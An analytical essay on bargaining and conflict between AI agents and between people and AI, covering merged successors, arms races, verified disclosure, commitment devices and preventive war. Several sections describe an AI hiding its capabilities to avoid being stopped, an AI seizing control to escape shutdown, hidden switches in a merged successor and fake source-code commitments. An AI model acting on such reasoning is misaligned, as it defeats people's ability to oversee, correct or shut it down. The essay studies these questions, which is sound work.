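After five independent observations as favourable to Alice as this one, her weight would be about 59,000 times Bob's. Both accept the rule in advance because each expects to be proved right. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) notes that the people who sign such a contract must still be willing to honour it after they learn who was right. Two AIs that have shut down can't back out, which is an advantage of the full merger.

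The result also corrects a detail in Dai's early proposal, which had the merged AI average the two agents' beliefs as well as their goals. With equal weights, a robot that did this would still split the cake, and Alice and Bob would each get 20 points instead of an expected 27.

The paperclip and thumbtack AIs' most important disagreement may be about who would win a war. A successor cannot settle that bet by watching the world, because the war never happens, but a simulated war could supply the missing observation. However, the theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees, and Critch points out that this is unrealistic when one party has seen evidence the other has not. That party might trade its information for a higher weight.

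### Doubts about merging

The discussion so far concerns idealised agents whose goals can be written down and added together. Critics of Dai's argument doubt that AIs will have explicit utility functions. If they don't, they may not be able to merge their goals any more easily than people can. Today's language models have no separate component that stores a goal. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment ranked outcomes consistently, but these rankings did not affect how well the models worked.

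Defenders of the argument reply that an AI that keeps improving itself may eventually give itself an explicit goal, because this would protect it from manipulation and make coordination easier. This is a prediction about systems that do not exist. They also reply that agents without utility functions could still negotiate over a successor whose values are a compromise. This claim is more modest, but such a merger would lose much of the precision that made merging attractive, because an agent that cannot state its own goal exactly cannot check exactly how well a successor would serve it.

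Even with clear goals, the agents need to verify the design. Marcellino points out in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* that the "source code" of an advanced AI may well be a neural network, and that formal proofs about its behaviour may be computationally infeasible. A commenter replied that this may no longer be true of superintelligences late in a period of rapid self-improvement. A design could also contain a hidden switch that restores one side's original goal after the other has shut down. Agents watching the construction would not detect the switch if they did not understand what they were building.

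A discussion titled *Proof of Collusion* describes a simpler deception. An AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if its counterpart does, shows it to the counterpart and claims it is its own source code. The counterpart cooperates, and the AI then does something else. The proposed remedies include audits of chip factories and secure hardware that runs only approved programs. A merger avoids part of this problem because the successor controls the resources, so it matters less what the original AIs are running. But each side still has to find out whether the other has handed over everything.

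This would be especially hard for the two AIs in Alexander's story. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away. If the AIs meet halfway, an outpost at the border would wait about 2.5 million years for an answer from its home galaxy. The outposts would therefore need the authority to make a deal alone, and each AI would have to accept the deal when news of it reached home. Neither outpost could inspect what the other side had kept in reserve a million light-years behind the border. The successor would also need many distant copies, all keeping the same goal without frequent contact.

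Critics of Dai's argument also object that they expect the ability to coordinate to improve gradually, as it has among humans, so AIs may spend a long time coordinating better than people without being able to merge. Current AI systems cannot merge in Dai's sense. Defenders answer that gradual improvement can still end in a merger, and that developers will search a far wider range of minds than evolution did. Both sides can be right, and borders and treaties would then matter most while AI agents are still too opaque to merge.

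### Arming for a better price

The strongest objection to all four settlements is that they reward threats. If an agent's share depends on what it would get in a war, the agent has a reason to prepare for one.

In an online exchange about merging, one participant argued that if shutting down a paperclip AI would destroy some quantity of resources, its opponent should merge with it and spend half that quantity on paperclips. The other replied that the paperclip AI would then want to make itself harder to shut down. Suppose the shutdown would destroy 20 units, so that the paperclip AI gets 10. If it builds defences that raise the loss to 40, it gets 20. The defences are worth building if they take less than 10 units to build. Its opponent can reason the same way, which leads to an arms race that could itself turn into war.

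The defender of merging answered that the AIs could predict the arms race and account for it in their deal without building anything. If the defences would use up 6 units, building them would leave the paperclip AI with 20 − 6 = 14. Both sides would therefore prefer to skip the defences and agree immediately to give it 17 units. Avoiding an arms race, like avoiding any other wasteful conflict, saves resources that the two sides can share.

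This answer is sound if three conditions hold. The AIs have to talk before they arm. Each has to know how few resources the other would need to arm, or one of them could exaggerate its ability and win a larger concession without building anything. And an agent that accepts a concession in return for not arming must be unable to arm afterwards, which a completed merger could ensure but a border treaty might not. The critic raised the problem of exaggeration, and the defender conceded that bargaining between AIs is very hard and that almost nothing is known about it. Critch also lists exaggeration among the unsolved problems for shared machines, because a party can get a higher weight by overstating how well it would do without a deal.

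The first condition fails in Alexander's story. Each AI has had its own galaxy for a very long time before they meet. If each expects it may someday meet a rival, and that the terms will depend on their relative strength, it has a reason to arm before there is anyone to bargain with.

Economists have modelled this problem for states that arm first and negotiate afterwards. In Skaperdas's example from the previous section, a settlement saves what the war would have destroyed, but both sides still spend as much on weapons as if they expected to fight. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, find a better result when peace also lets the countries trade. Each country splits its resources between weapons and production. They then either fight over everything that remains, which rules out trade, or divide it and trade.

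How much the countries arm depends on the rule of division. The model covers an equal split of the surplus and Nash's rule, both described in the previous section, as well as equal sacrifice, in which each side gives up the same amount compared with the best settlement it could hope for. The table shows the model's results when each country starts with 100 units and trade lets an evenly divided stock produce 41% more.

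| Outcome | Each side's weapons | Each side's final payoff |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 50 |
| Equal split of the surplus | 41 | 83 |
| Nash's rule | 37 | 90 |
| Equal sacrifice | 31 | 97 |
| Peace without weapons | 0 | 141 |

Every settlement is much better than war, but each still wastes almost a third or more of the resources on weapons that nobody uses. How much is wasted depends on how strongly an extra weapon changes the division. Equal sacrifice rewards arming the least because it gives the least weight to what each side would get in a war.

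The countries can sometimes do without weapons. If trade at least doubles what an evenly divided stock can produce, neither country arms under equal sacrifice, because each side's best possible settlement no longer depends on its military strength. An equal split of the surplus can also support an unarmed peace for some large gains from trade, although the same conditions can produce an armed one. Under Nash's rule, the countries always arm. For AIs, this suggests that the choice of bargaining rule could matter as much as the ability to enforce a deal, and that Nash's rule, a common choice in theory, has a drawback that is easy to overlook.

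Peace is less likely if the countries have to renegotiate. *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2023) extends the model to two periods. Countries that settle in the first period have to settle again in the second, and may have to arm again to do it. A country that wins a war in the first period has no rival left, so it needs no weapons in the second. War can therefore be attractive because it saves on future weapons, even though peace is always better within a single period.

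If war is destructive enough, peace is stable whatever the initial division of resources. If war is only moderately destructive and trade brings small gains, an armed peace is stable only between countries of unequal size. Evenly matched countries arm more heavily, so each would save more on arms by eliminating the other. When the countries are unequal, the smaller one has too few resources to gain much from an attack, and the larger one would gain less by removing a weak rival.

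In this model, countries that care more about the future are less likely to keep the peace, because they put more value on the weapons they would not have to buy after defeating a rival. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite an experiment with human subjects by McBride and Skaperdas (2014) that supports this prediction. AIs that plan over millions of years would care far more about the future than states do, so a border treaty between them could be less stable than one between states. A merger would give them the same saving without a war, since a single successor has no rival to arm against. But it would not recover what the two AIs had already spent on weapons to get a higher weight in the successor's goals.

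## A rival that hides its strength

Most of the settlements described so far require both agents to know roughly how a war would go, but often only one does. A may not know how well B's weapons work, and B may want to keep that secret. A then has to guess the least B will accept, and if the guess is too low, they fight.

### One offer to an unknown rival

Suppose the prize is worth 100 units and a war takes 10 units from each agent. A beats a weak B with probability 0.7 and a strong B with probability 0.4. B knows whether it is weak or strong, but A does not. A makes a single offer, and if B refuses it, they go to war.

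A weak B expects 30 − 10 = 20 units from war, so it accepts any offer of at least 20. A strong B expects 60 − 10 = 50, so it accepts nothing below 50. An offer between 20 and 50 would give a weak B more than it needs and still fail to satisfy a strong one, so A's two sensible offers are 20 and 50.

| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| A offers 50 | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |
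| A offers 20 | A gets 80, B gets 20 | War: A expects 30, B expects 50 |

Let q be the probability that B is strong. The high offer leaves A with 50 units for certain. The low offer leaves A with an average of 80 × (1 − q) + 30 × q = 80 − 50q. When q is below 0.6, this average is more than 50, so A makes the low offer and fights every strong B it meets. If q is 0.5, A expects 55 units from the low offer, but half of its encounters end in war. Scholars of war call this a risk-reward trade-off, because A accepts some risk of war in return for a better settlement when there is no war.

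DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give the general rule, which comes from a model of war between states by Slantchev and Tarar. A gambles when q is less than

(s − w) / (s − w + a + b)

Here s is a strong B's chance of winning, w is a weak B's chance, and a and b are the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. In the example, the threshold is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If war cost each side 30 units, the threshold would fall to one third. If it cost each side only 2, the threshold would rise to about 0.88, and A would gamble even when most of its possible rivals were strong.

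The risk of war can fall as the share of strong rivals, q, rises. More than half of all encounters end in war at q = 0.55, but none do at q = 0.65, because A then finds it worthwhile to give every rival 50.

### Why B cannot just announce its strength

If A believed B's claims about its strength, a weak B could claim to be strong and get 50 units instead of 20. A therefore ignores such claims, even when they are true.

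A different bargaining procedure can help, but only in some cases. If A cannot check what B says, a procedure that always keeps the peace has to give a weak B and a strong B the same average share, because otherwise one would imitate the other. That share must be at least 50, or a strong B would fight, so A gets at most 50. But A expects 60 − 30q from fighting whoever it meets, which is more than 50 if q is below one third. In that case, no procedure that A would willingly join can rule out war. If q is between one third and 0.6, A would accept a fixed 50–50 rule rather than fight everyone, but it will still risk war if it is free to make the offer. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a similar limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 for trade between a buyer and a seller.

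### When proof ends secrecy

Suppose inspectors can measure B's strength and B cannot fool them. Suppose also that A splits the surplus equally with any rival whose strength it knows, so a strong B gets 60 units and a weak B gets 30. A strong B will then let the inspectors in. A knows this, so if B keeps them out, A can conclude that B is weak.

The same reasoning works with many levels of strength. The strongest rivals prove their strength so that A does not mistake them for average ones. The strongest of those that remain then have the same reason to prove theirs, and so on until only the weakest are left, and they have nothing to gain by it. Economists call this unravelling. Because of it, the ability to prove one's strength can be enough to end secrecy.

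Unravelling can fail if inspections are expensive, or if A is unsure whether B can prove anything. It can also fail if B gains nothing by proving its strength. If A still makes a single final offer, a strong B that proves its strength will be offered exactly 50, which is no better than war. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which the informed party does not favour full disclosure because the other side would then leave it with only its minimum payoff. In some equilibria, the informed party does worse than it would with no evidence to show.

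### When proof exposes a weakness

DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example of a more serious obstacle. A country has a weak point in one of two places, and its rival does not know which. Inspectors who measure the country's strength will also find the weak point.

Suppose that in a surprise attack on B's weak point, A gains 5 units and B loses 15, but that A loses 8 if it attacks the wrong place. An uninformed A has an even chance of guessing right and would lose 1.5 units on average, so it does not attack. If a strong B lets the inspectors in, A offers it 60 units and then attacks the weak point, leaving B with 45. B does better to keep the inspectors out and fight for an expected 50. A can then no longer treat a refusal as a sign of weakness, so unravelling stops and strong rivals again end up at war.

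The problem disappears if B can prove its strength without revealing the weak point. This may be hard for an AI agent. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that an agent that can only prove something by sharing its source code or all the parameters of its neural network may also reveal how it can be exploited.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

Their solution is to let B reveal its secrets only if A has committed not to exploit them. The published version of the paper, *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), sets this out for idealised agents. Each agent hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can read the other agent's device. Each device decides whether to reveal its owner's secrets and what its owner will do.

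In the example, B's device could reveal everything if A's device commits A to offer B a share equal to B's chance of winning and to leave the weak point alone. Otherwise, B's device would reveal nothing and refuse every offer. If A's device makes the commitment, a strong B gets 60 units and a weak B gets 30, leaving A with 40 or 70. Each side then has 10 units more than it would expect from war.

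A can no longer gamble on the low offer, because B's device now refuses all offers from an uncommitted A. If q is 0.2, that gamble used to bring A 70 units on average, so A might prefer it to the new arrangement, which brings 64. But A's alternative now is to fight whichever B it faces, which is worth 54.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome in equilibrium, including efficient ones, as long as it meets one condition. Each agent, whatever its secret, must expect at least as much as it could get if the others punished it and kept their own secrets from it. An earlier theorem by Forges, for devices that cannot verify secrets, covers only outcomes in which no agent gains by lying about its secret. That excludes giving 60 to a strong B and 30 to a weak one, because a weak B would claim to be strong. When disclosure is verified, a weak B cannot pass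 as strong.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The devices must read each other correctly, their commitments must be binding, and evidence must be impossible to forge. The agents must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each type of rival is, and share a source of randomness that they all trust.

Even then, the theorem shows only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. Another equilibrium gives a weak B 20 units and a strong B 50, so A keeps the whole surplus. If A's device accepts only that division and B's device accepts only the other, A and B may fight even though both would have been willing to reveal everything.

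The devices could also reach a deadlock in which each waits for the other to commit first and neither reveals anything. They could avoid this by cooperating only with one exact program, but they would then punish a rival whose program did the same thing with different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead design a program that simulates its counterpart and cooperates if the counterpart would. Because the counterpart may be simulating it in turn, the program also has a small chance, at each level of simulation, of cooperating without checking. The nested simulations are certain to end once that chance comes up at two levels in a row.

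This takes a lot of computation. With a 1% chance at each level, two in a row take about 10,000 levels on average. If the largest possible payoff is 100, an agent that cheats against the program can gain at most about 2 units. Lowering the chance to 0.1% reduces that gain to about 0.2 units but raises the average depth to about a million levels. Clever programming might avoid much of this work, but the proof guarantees only that the process eventually ends.

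### Could AI agents do this better than people?

A human inspector who has seen a weak point cannot forget it on request. AI agents might avoid this problem by using copies of themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies work out what each agent's device would reveal and do, and report only that. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents.

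*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for war. Each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons and negotiate a settlement, and the generals then take a pill that makes them forget what they saw. No such pill exists, but developers can delete an instance of a language model. In the example, A would still learn from the size of the settlement that B is strong, but this does B no harm as long as A does not find out where the weak point is.

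Some of the hardware already exists. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor that keeps its data secret and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Schlegel and Sun cite measurements showing that using one slows recent NVIDIA chips by no more than 7%. They also note that researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by studying the timing of memory use and other side effects. An agent whose survival depended on keeping its weak point secret might not accept that risk.

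The box does not prevent the deception described in the previous section, in which an agent shows its rival a program it does not follow. The hardware can prove which program is running inside the box, but not that the same program controls B's weapons outside it.

The opacity of neural networks, which makes a merger hard to verify, is a problem here too. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that agents trained by different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing source code or commitment strategies may be impractical and that different implementations may be incompatible. Even an accurate inspection can leave the agents in disagreement, since neither may know how new weapons would perform in a war nobody has fought before.

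Agents may also lack the time to build and test the box before the dispute. They may be racing other agents for power, and stopping to do this work could leave them behind or open to attack. If B is about to become stronger, an honest account of its strength today will not be enough to reassure A. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and commitment ability that their result requires.

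### Language models with something to hide

Existing language models usually bargain with messages and offers that the other side cannot verify. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested how well this works with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the baseline experiment's 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself over a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand for its product was high or low, while the seller knew only that high and low demand were equally likely. The two sides had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and each round of delay reduced the value of a deal.

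The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and obtained 95.4% of the possible surplus before the cost of delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers, and the delay reduced the surplus they kept to 66.2%. The most capable models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, always reached agreement and never accepted a contract that lost them money, whereas the weakest group accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations. But the most capable models took the most rounds, and after the cost of delay they did no better than the weakest.

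A buyer with low demand is like a strong B because it needs better terms and wants the seller to know it. Low-demand buyers tried to signal their type in about 65% of their turns. High-demand buyers, who gain by imitating them, did so in only about 14%. Sellers who moved first proposed an average of 60.5 units, close to the average demand of 60. That quantity suits neither buyers who expect to sell 80 nor those who expect to sell 40. It is like A offering 35 when the least B would accept is either 20 or 50. This mistake wastes time in a ten-round negotiation, but if A could make only one offer, it would lead to war with every strong B.

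Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied how models use private information. They had five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap, again with each model playing both sides. The four conditions varied whether both sides, one side or neither knew the other's price limit, and each model played 80 negotiations under each condition. A deal was always possible, and the models made one at least 97.5% of the time.

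Surprisingly, the uninformed side did better. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Opus 4.7's buyers got 69% of the surplus and its sellers got 28%. When only the buyer knew both limits, the sellers got 64%. Not knowing the other side's limit worked like a commitment to a hard position. The uninformed agents opened with demands beyond that limit in about two thirds of negotiations, and the informed agents conceded more than they did when both sides knew both limits.

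This success would not carry over to A's problem. An uninformed agent could demand too much at first and then ask for less in a later round. If the first refusal meant war, that opening demand would be the same gamble A faces, and a strong B would fight.

The informed agents were not very honest either. GPT-5.2 rated their truthfulness from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for being fully helpful even against their own interest. When only one side was informed, the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for statements that are misleading but technically true. The uninformed agents scored slightly above the midpoint on a similar scale for trust. A second judge, from another developer, gave different scores but ranked the experiments in nearly the same order. Agents like these would have good reason to demand proof from a rival with real secrets.

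Neither experiment included cases in which no deal was possible. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models played 15,000 negotiations. In a third of them, no price was profitable for both sides. Buyers accepted a loss in at most 0.4% of those cases and sellers in at most 2.3%. The best-performing model opened with extreme demands and conceded gradually, and it had the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of agreement. It could seek a better price without making a deal less likely, because it could learn about its counterpart from each refusal.

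People also miss possible gains when values are private. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then ran the same games with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with purpose-built statistical agents. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and the best language model 62%. The statistical agents did better, reaching up to 80% across the different versions. Their partners often rejected their self-interested proposals, but each rejection used up only one of nine turns.

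Training can change how much risk a model takes. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. It got better prices but became less honest, and when they trained it against itself, the two sides closed fewer deals than before. Bergemann and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained Qwen3 models in two stages. Imitating examples of bargaining roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus, but they reached agreement less often. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, then restored many of the deals but reduced the extra surplus. They attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal. A developer's choice of reward could therefore influence whether an agent in A's position offers 50 or gambles on 20.

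## A rival that is about to grow stronger

Suppose inspectors have measured B's strength and A trusts the result. The agents agree on each side's chance of winning a war, and neither is hiding anything relevant. They may still fight if both know that B will soon be much stronger, because B cannot guarantee today how it will behave once it is. Political scientists use the term preventive war for a war that a declining party starts before its rival can overtake it.

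### Two prizes and a closing window

Suppose a prize of 100 units is available in each of two periods. Each side loses 10 units by fighting a war, and the winner of a war in the first period gets both prizes. A's chance of winning a war is 0.8 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second.

If A attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units, and B expects 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. If they keep the peace, B can give A at most the whole first prize of 100 units now. In the second period, B could expect 80 − 10 = 70 units from fighting, so it will concede no more than 30. A therefore attacks, because peace would bring it at most 100 + 30 = 130 units.

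| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 150 | 30 |
| Peace, with no way to bind B | at most 130 | at least 70 |
| Binding promise of 80 units to A in each period | 160 | 40 |

Both agents prefer the binding promise to war. It fails because B owes the second payment after it has become strong enough to refuse.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this kind of failure between states that have no secrets from each other. In the paper, a side's power is what it could secure by fighting. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows from one period to the next by more than the surplus, which is the amount war would destroy. Here B could secure 30 units now and 70 later, a rise of 40. War now would leave the two sides with 180 of the 200 units, so the surplus is 20 and the condition is met.

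A smaller shift would allow a settlement. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, an equal split of the second period's surplus would give A 60 units. B could then avoid war by giving A slightly more than 90 units of the first prize, and would still end up with almost 50 across both periods. A more destructive war could also allow a settlement. If each side lost more than 20 units by fighting, A would do better to accept the first prize and whatever B conceded later, provided B conceded nearly as much as it could.

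Loans or foreign aid could also fill the gap. Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, points out that they increase what the rising side can pay today. With a loan of just over 20 units, B could keep A from attacking and repay it out of its second prize. But then the lender, rather than A, would have to trust B to pay later.

Powell turned to commitment problems partly because secrecy explains long wars poorly. A quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. Secrecy alone also makes it hard to explain Britain's path to war in 1939. In the model where A makes a single offer to an unknown rival, B, A fights only because it doesn't know what B will accept. Yet Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's demands.

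### Striking first

A similar problem can arise between agents whose strength is not changing. Suppose A and B are equally strong and both want a prize worth 100 units. Each would lose 10 units by going to war, but whichever strikes first wins the prize with probability 0.65. Striking first is worth 65 − 10 = 55 units to either agent. No division of 100 units gives both of them 55, so at least one will always prefer to attack.

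If A attacks, it expects 55 units and B expects 25, so both would still do better with a division such as 60–40. But B could get 55 by attacking first, and it can't credibly promise not to. Powell explains this as another shift in power, since an agent that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. With these costs, peace is possible only if striking first adds no more than 10 percentage points to an agent's chance of winning.

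Sometimes the prize is a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. Giving up part of it today weakens a state in the next negotiation. Fearon found that this need not lead to war. If each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger side can take the territory piece by piece, and the weaker side never does better by fighting.

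War requires a sudden jump in one side's odds of winning, such as from gaining a mountain pass. In Powell's version of the model, if a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Powell doubts that single pieces of territory often matter this much.

### How often power shifts this fast

Powell has a similar doubt about preventive war in general. For such a war to occur, the shift in power has to be larger than everything the two sides would save by settling, and a side that sees the shift coming can often respond by arming more heavily. The best statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties that expected to lose power were more likely to make their policies hard to reverse. Powell thinks this evidence has limited relevance to places with weak institutions.

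The theory is also hard to test on wars. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that a proper test needs a measure of how leaders expected power to change, and observed power doesn't provide one.

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a further objection that he developed with Alexandre Debs. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power between states result from a decision to invest in weapons. If rivals can see the investment, they will attack before it makes the state stronger, so a state that expects this will not invest. War therefore occurs only if rivals are unsure whether the state is investing.

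This reasoning works in the two-period example if B can choose whether to grow. If B stays weak, A's chance of winning remains 0.8, and A can enforce an 80–20 split in the second period without any promise. B ends up with 40 units. If B visibly starts to grow, A attacks and B expects only 30. B therefore does better by staying weak, as long as A can see whether B is growing. A rival might notice an AI agent building a data centre, but an agent that improves by rewriting its own software could be much harder to observe.

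### Goldstein's argument about people and AI

Goldstein applies the theory of preventive war to people and AI systems of roughly human-level power, with people as the declining side. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to grow stronger quickly. First, models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and developers have a financial incentive to supply both. Second, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Third, AI systems that help improve AI could make each advance speed up the next.

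The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Goldstein draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that a fast shift leaves the declining side less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach an accommodation. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, for example, was meant to prevent a sudden change in the balance of power.

Goldstein expects some of the most important disputes to be about power. An AI may want the right to improve itself, while people may want an off switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even limited permission would shift power. This seems too pessimistic given Fearon's result, since rivals can bargain over a series of small shifts. The danger is greatest if a small permission could lead to a sudden jump in ability.

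Two other causes of war in Goldstein's account make the problem worse. People and AIs may disagree about who would win, since they have never fought each other and standard AI tests are a poor guide to military strength. They may also be unable to keep a war limited. Human enemies often limit wars by respecting obvious boundaries, which Goldstein calls focal points, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no territory or civilians of its own, so there would be fewer ways for one side to show restraint and the other to match it.

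Goldstein's main remedy for shifting power is to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, including by restricting AI's role in improving AI. Other proposals address the remaining causes:

- Better tests of military capability, more research into how AI systems work, and war games could bring the two sides' forecasts closer together.
- Giving AIs a physical territory, such as Antarctica, could create a border that both sides recognise.
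- Trade, supported by contract and property rights for AIs, would make peace more valuable.
- Including AIs in democratic institutions might help because democracies rarely fight each other.

Of these proposals, only the limit on growth directly reduces the shift in power, but someone would have to enforce it on every developer. It may also conflict with the proposal for better tests. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people who would stop a highly capable AI if they recognised it. In the model, if such an AI loses little by hiding its ability and hiding usually works, every highly capable AI that values being allowed to continue will hide, even one that shares people's goals. Tests would then fail to detect the AIs that people most need to identify.

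Goldstein's readers questioned whether people and AIs would form two unified sides. Goldstein replied that the argument needs only one AI, or a group acting together, powerful enough to compete with states. Another reader doubted that "human-level" covers a wide range of abilities. If AI passes through that range quickly, people will have little time to bargain before they become much weaker than AI, so they have more reason to act early.

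The situation differs for two AI agents because both may be improving. If they improve at the same rate, the odds of a war between them may hardly change, but the danger rises when one expects to pull ahead of the other.

### States racing to build AI

Preventive war could also break out between states that fear each other's AI. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or fully defend itself against one. If so, even a large lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders act on what they believe, so they might attack if they feared a rival would soon be able to disarm them with a first strike, even if no such strike were possible.

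*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two more reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. The first offers little lasting protection, because it depends on leaders continuing to underestimate the technology.

### When an AI would choose to fight

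In Goldstein's account, people have a reason to strike early. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) instead models the choice facing an AI that people might shut down. The AI earns one point of reward for each step it runs. In each step, people shut it down with a fixed probability unless it seizes control. A takeover always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown, but the AI takes a one-time penalty and loses that step's reward.

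Suppose the AI values each step's reward 1% less than the previous step's, and the risk of shutdown is 1% per step. Cooperating is worth about 50 points, and a takeover is worth 99 points minus whatever the AI loses by fighting. The AI therefore fights if it would lose less than about 49 points by doing so. A less patient AI, which discounts each step by 10% and faces a 10% risk of shutdown per step, would fight only if it would lose less than about 4 points.

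Saklakov then adds to the model people who know the AI's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by taking over, people do better to shut it down first, so peace is not an equilibrium. If a takeover would leave the AI worse off, perhaps because it shares human values, both sides can live in peace. Saklakov concludes that people should make sure an AI never has a motive to take over.

This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that a takeover cannot fail. If half of all attempts failed and led to shutdown, an attempt in the example with a 1% risk would be worth at most 49.5 points, slightly less than cooperating, even with no points deducted for the fight itself. Patience alone would then not be enough reason to fight, though a patient AI could still have good reason to if its odds of success were better than even.

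The model also does not let people and the AI bargain. If people could credibly reduce the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, cooperating would be worth about 91 points to the AI, and it would fight only if a takeover used up less than about 8 points. Part of the conflict in the model therefore arises because people cannot commit to a lower risk of shutdown. But people might reasonably refuse such a deal, because being able to shut down an AI is one of their main protections.

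In Saklakov's model, the AI attacks immediately or never because its power does not grow. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting made a takeover easier or more likely to succeed. An AI in that position might cooperate while it was weak, and people who understood this would have a reason to act against it before it grew stronger.

### Could a growing AI bind itself?

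Some writers on AI expect advanced agents to solve these problems by making promises they cannot break. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program, described in the previous section, simulates its counterpart. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called FairBot, which instead uses its counterpart's code to reason about how the counterpart will behave. Two FairBots can prove that they will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, even though each one's decision seems to depend on the other's.

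Language models can already reason about such programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85% on a test of this skill. But reading a short program is much easier than predicting the behaviour of a neural network. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that the standard theory gives each program its opponent's exact code, and develops a version in which a program has only a belief about its opponent.

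B's promise also has to hold after B grows stronger. Schlegel and Sun note that commitments through code can fail if an agent changes the code after inspection. An agent rapidly improving itself may have to change much of its code. B could also keep a hidden copy of itself that never accepted the promise.

B might do better to build its more powerful successor to value the treaty for its own sake. In the example, the successor would then want to give A 80 units in the second period. B has a reason to build it this way because B gets 40 units under the treaty and expects only 30 from war. A successor that valued the treaty this way would also have a reason to keep that goal through later upgrades. A and B could instead build a joint successor. In either case, A must be able to check the design before B grows stronger.

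A doesn't have to be certain that B will keep its promise. Suppose that if B breaks it, the two sides split the second period's surplus equally, which gives A 20 units. A will accept 80 units now and a promise of 80 later if it is at least 83% sure that B will keep its promise. If B offers all 100 units now and promises 60 later, A needs to be only 75% sure, so B can make up for some lack of trust by giving A more now.

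*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that partial reassurance could also be useful between states. It examines how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive advantage over its rivals if it gained one through AI. If rivals were very confident that the United States would gain and abuse such an advantage, reassuring them would be difficult and might require technical breakthroughs. If they were less certain, more modest measures could keep them from becoming afraid enough to go to war.

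### The order in which abilities arrive

Even if advanced AIs can eventually make binding commitments, they may learn to fight before then. An agent can develop a weapon alone and in secret, but to make a credible commitment it needs a rival that can understand and verify what it has done. This is harder when the rival is much less capable, as people might be. Mohseni warns that a commitment device has to keep binding a party that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it.

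A gains little from a way to make binding promises if it arrives after B has grown. By then B expects 70 units from war and has no reason to accept the 20 it would have agreed to earlier. Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion in a two-period model in which people can halt AI development but cannot attack. They may halt it even when continuing could benefit both sides, because the AI cannot commit to giving them a large enough share later. If the AI can make a binding promise in the first period, people halt development only when no available division would make continuing better for both. Mohseni therefore recommends building commitment devices while people can still stop the transition, since the terms will depend on each side's bargaining power when the two sides agree on them.

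Progress in AI could also make promises easier to verify, and nobody knows whether methods of deception will improve faster than methods of detection. Limiting the growth of AI, as Goldstein proposes, would allow more time to develop ways to verify promises before the balance of power changes. But the limit would have to restrict dangerous abilities without stopping the research that could make an agent's promises credible, and the two may be hard to separate.

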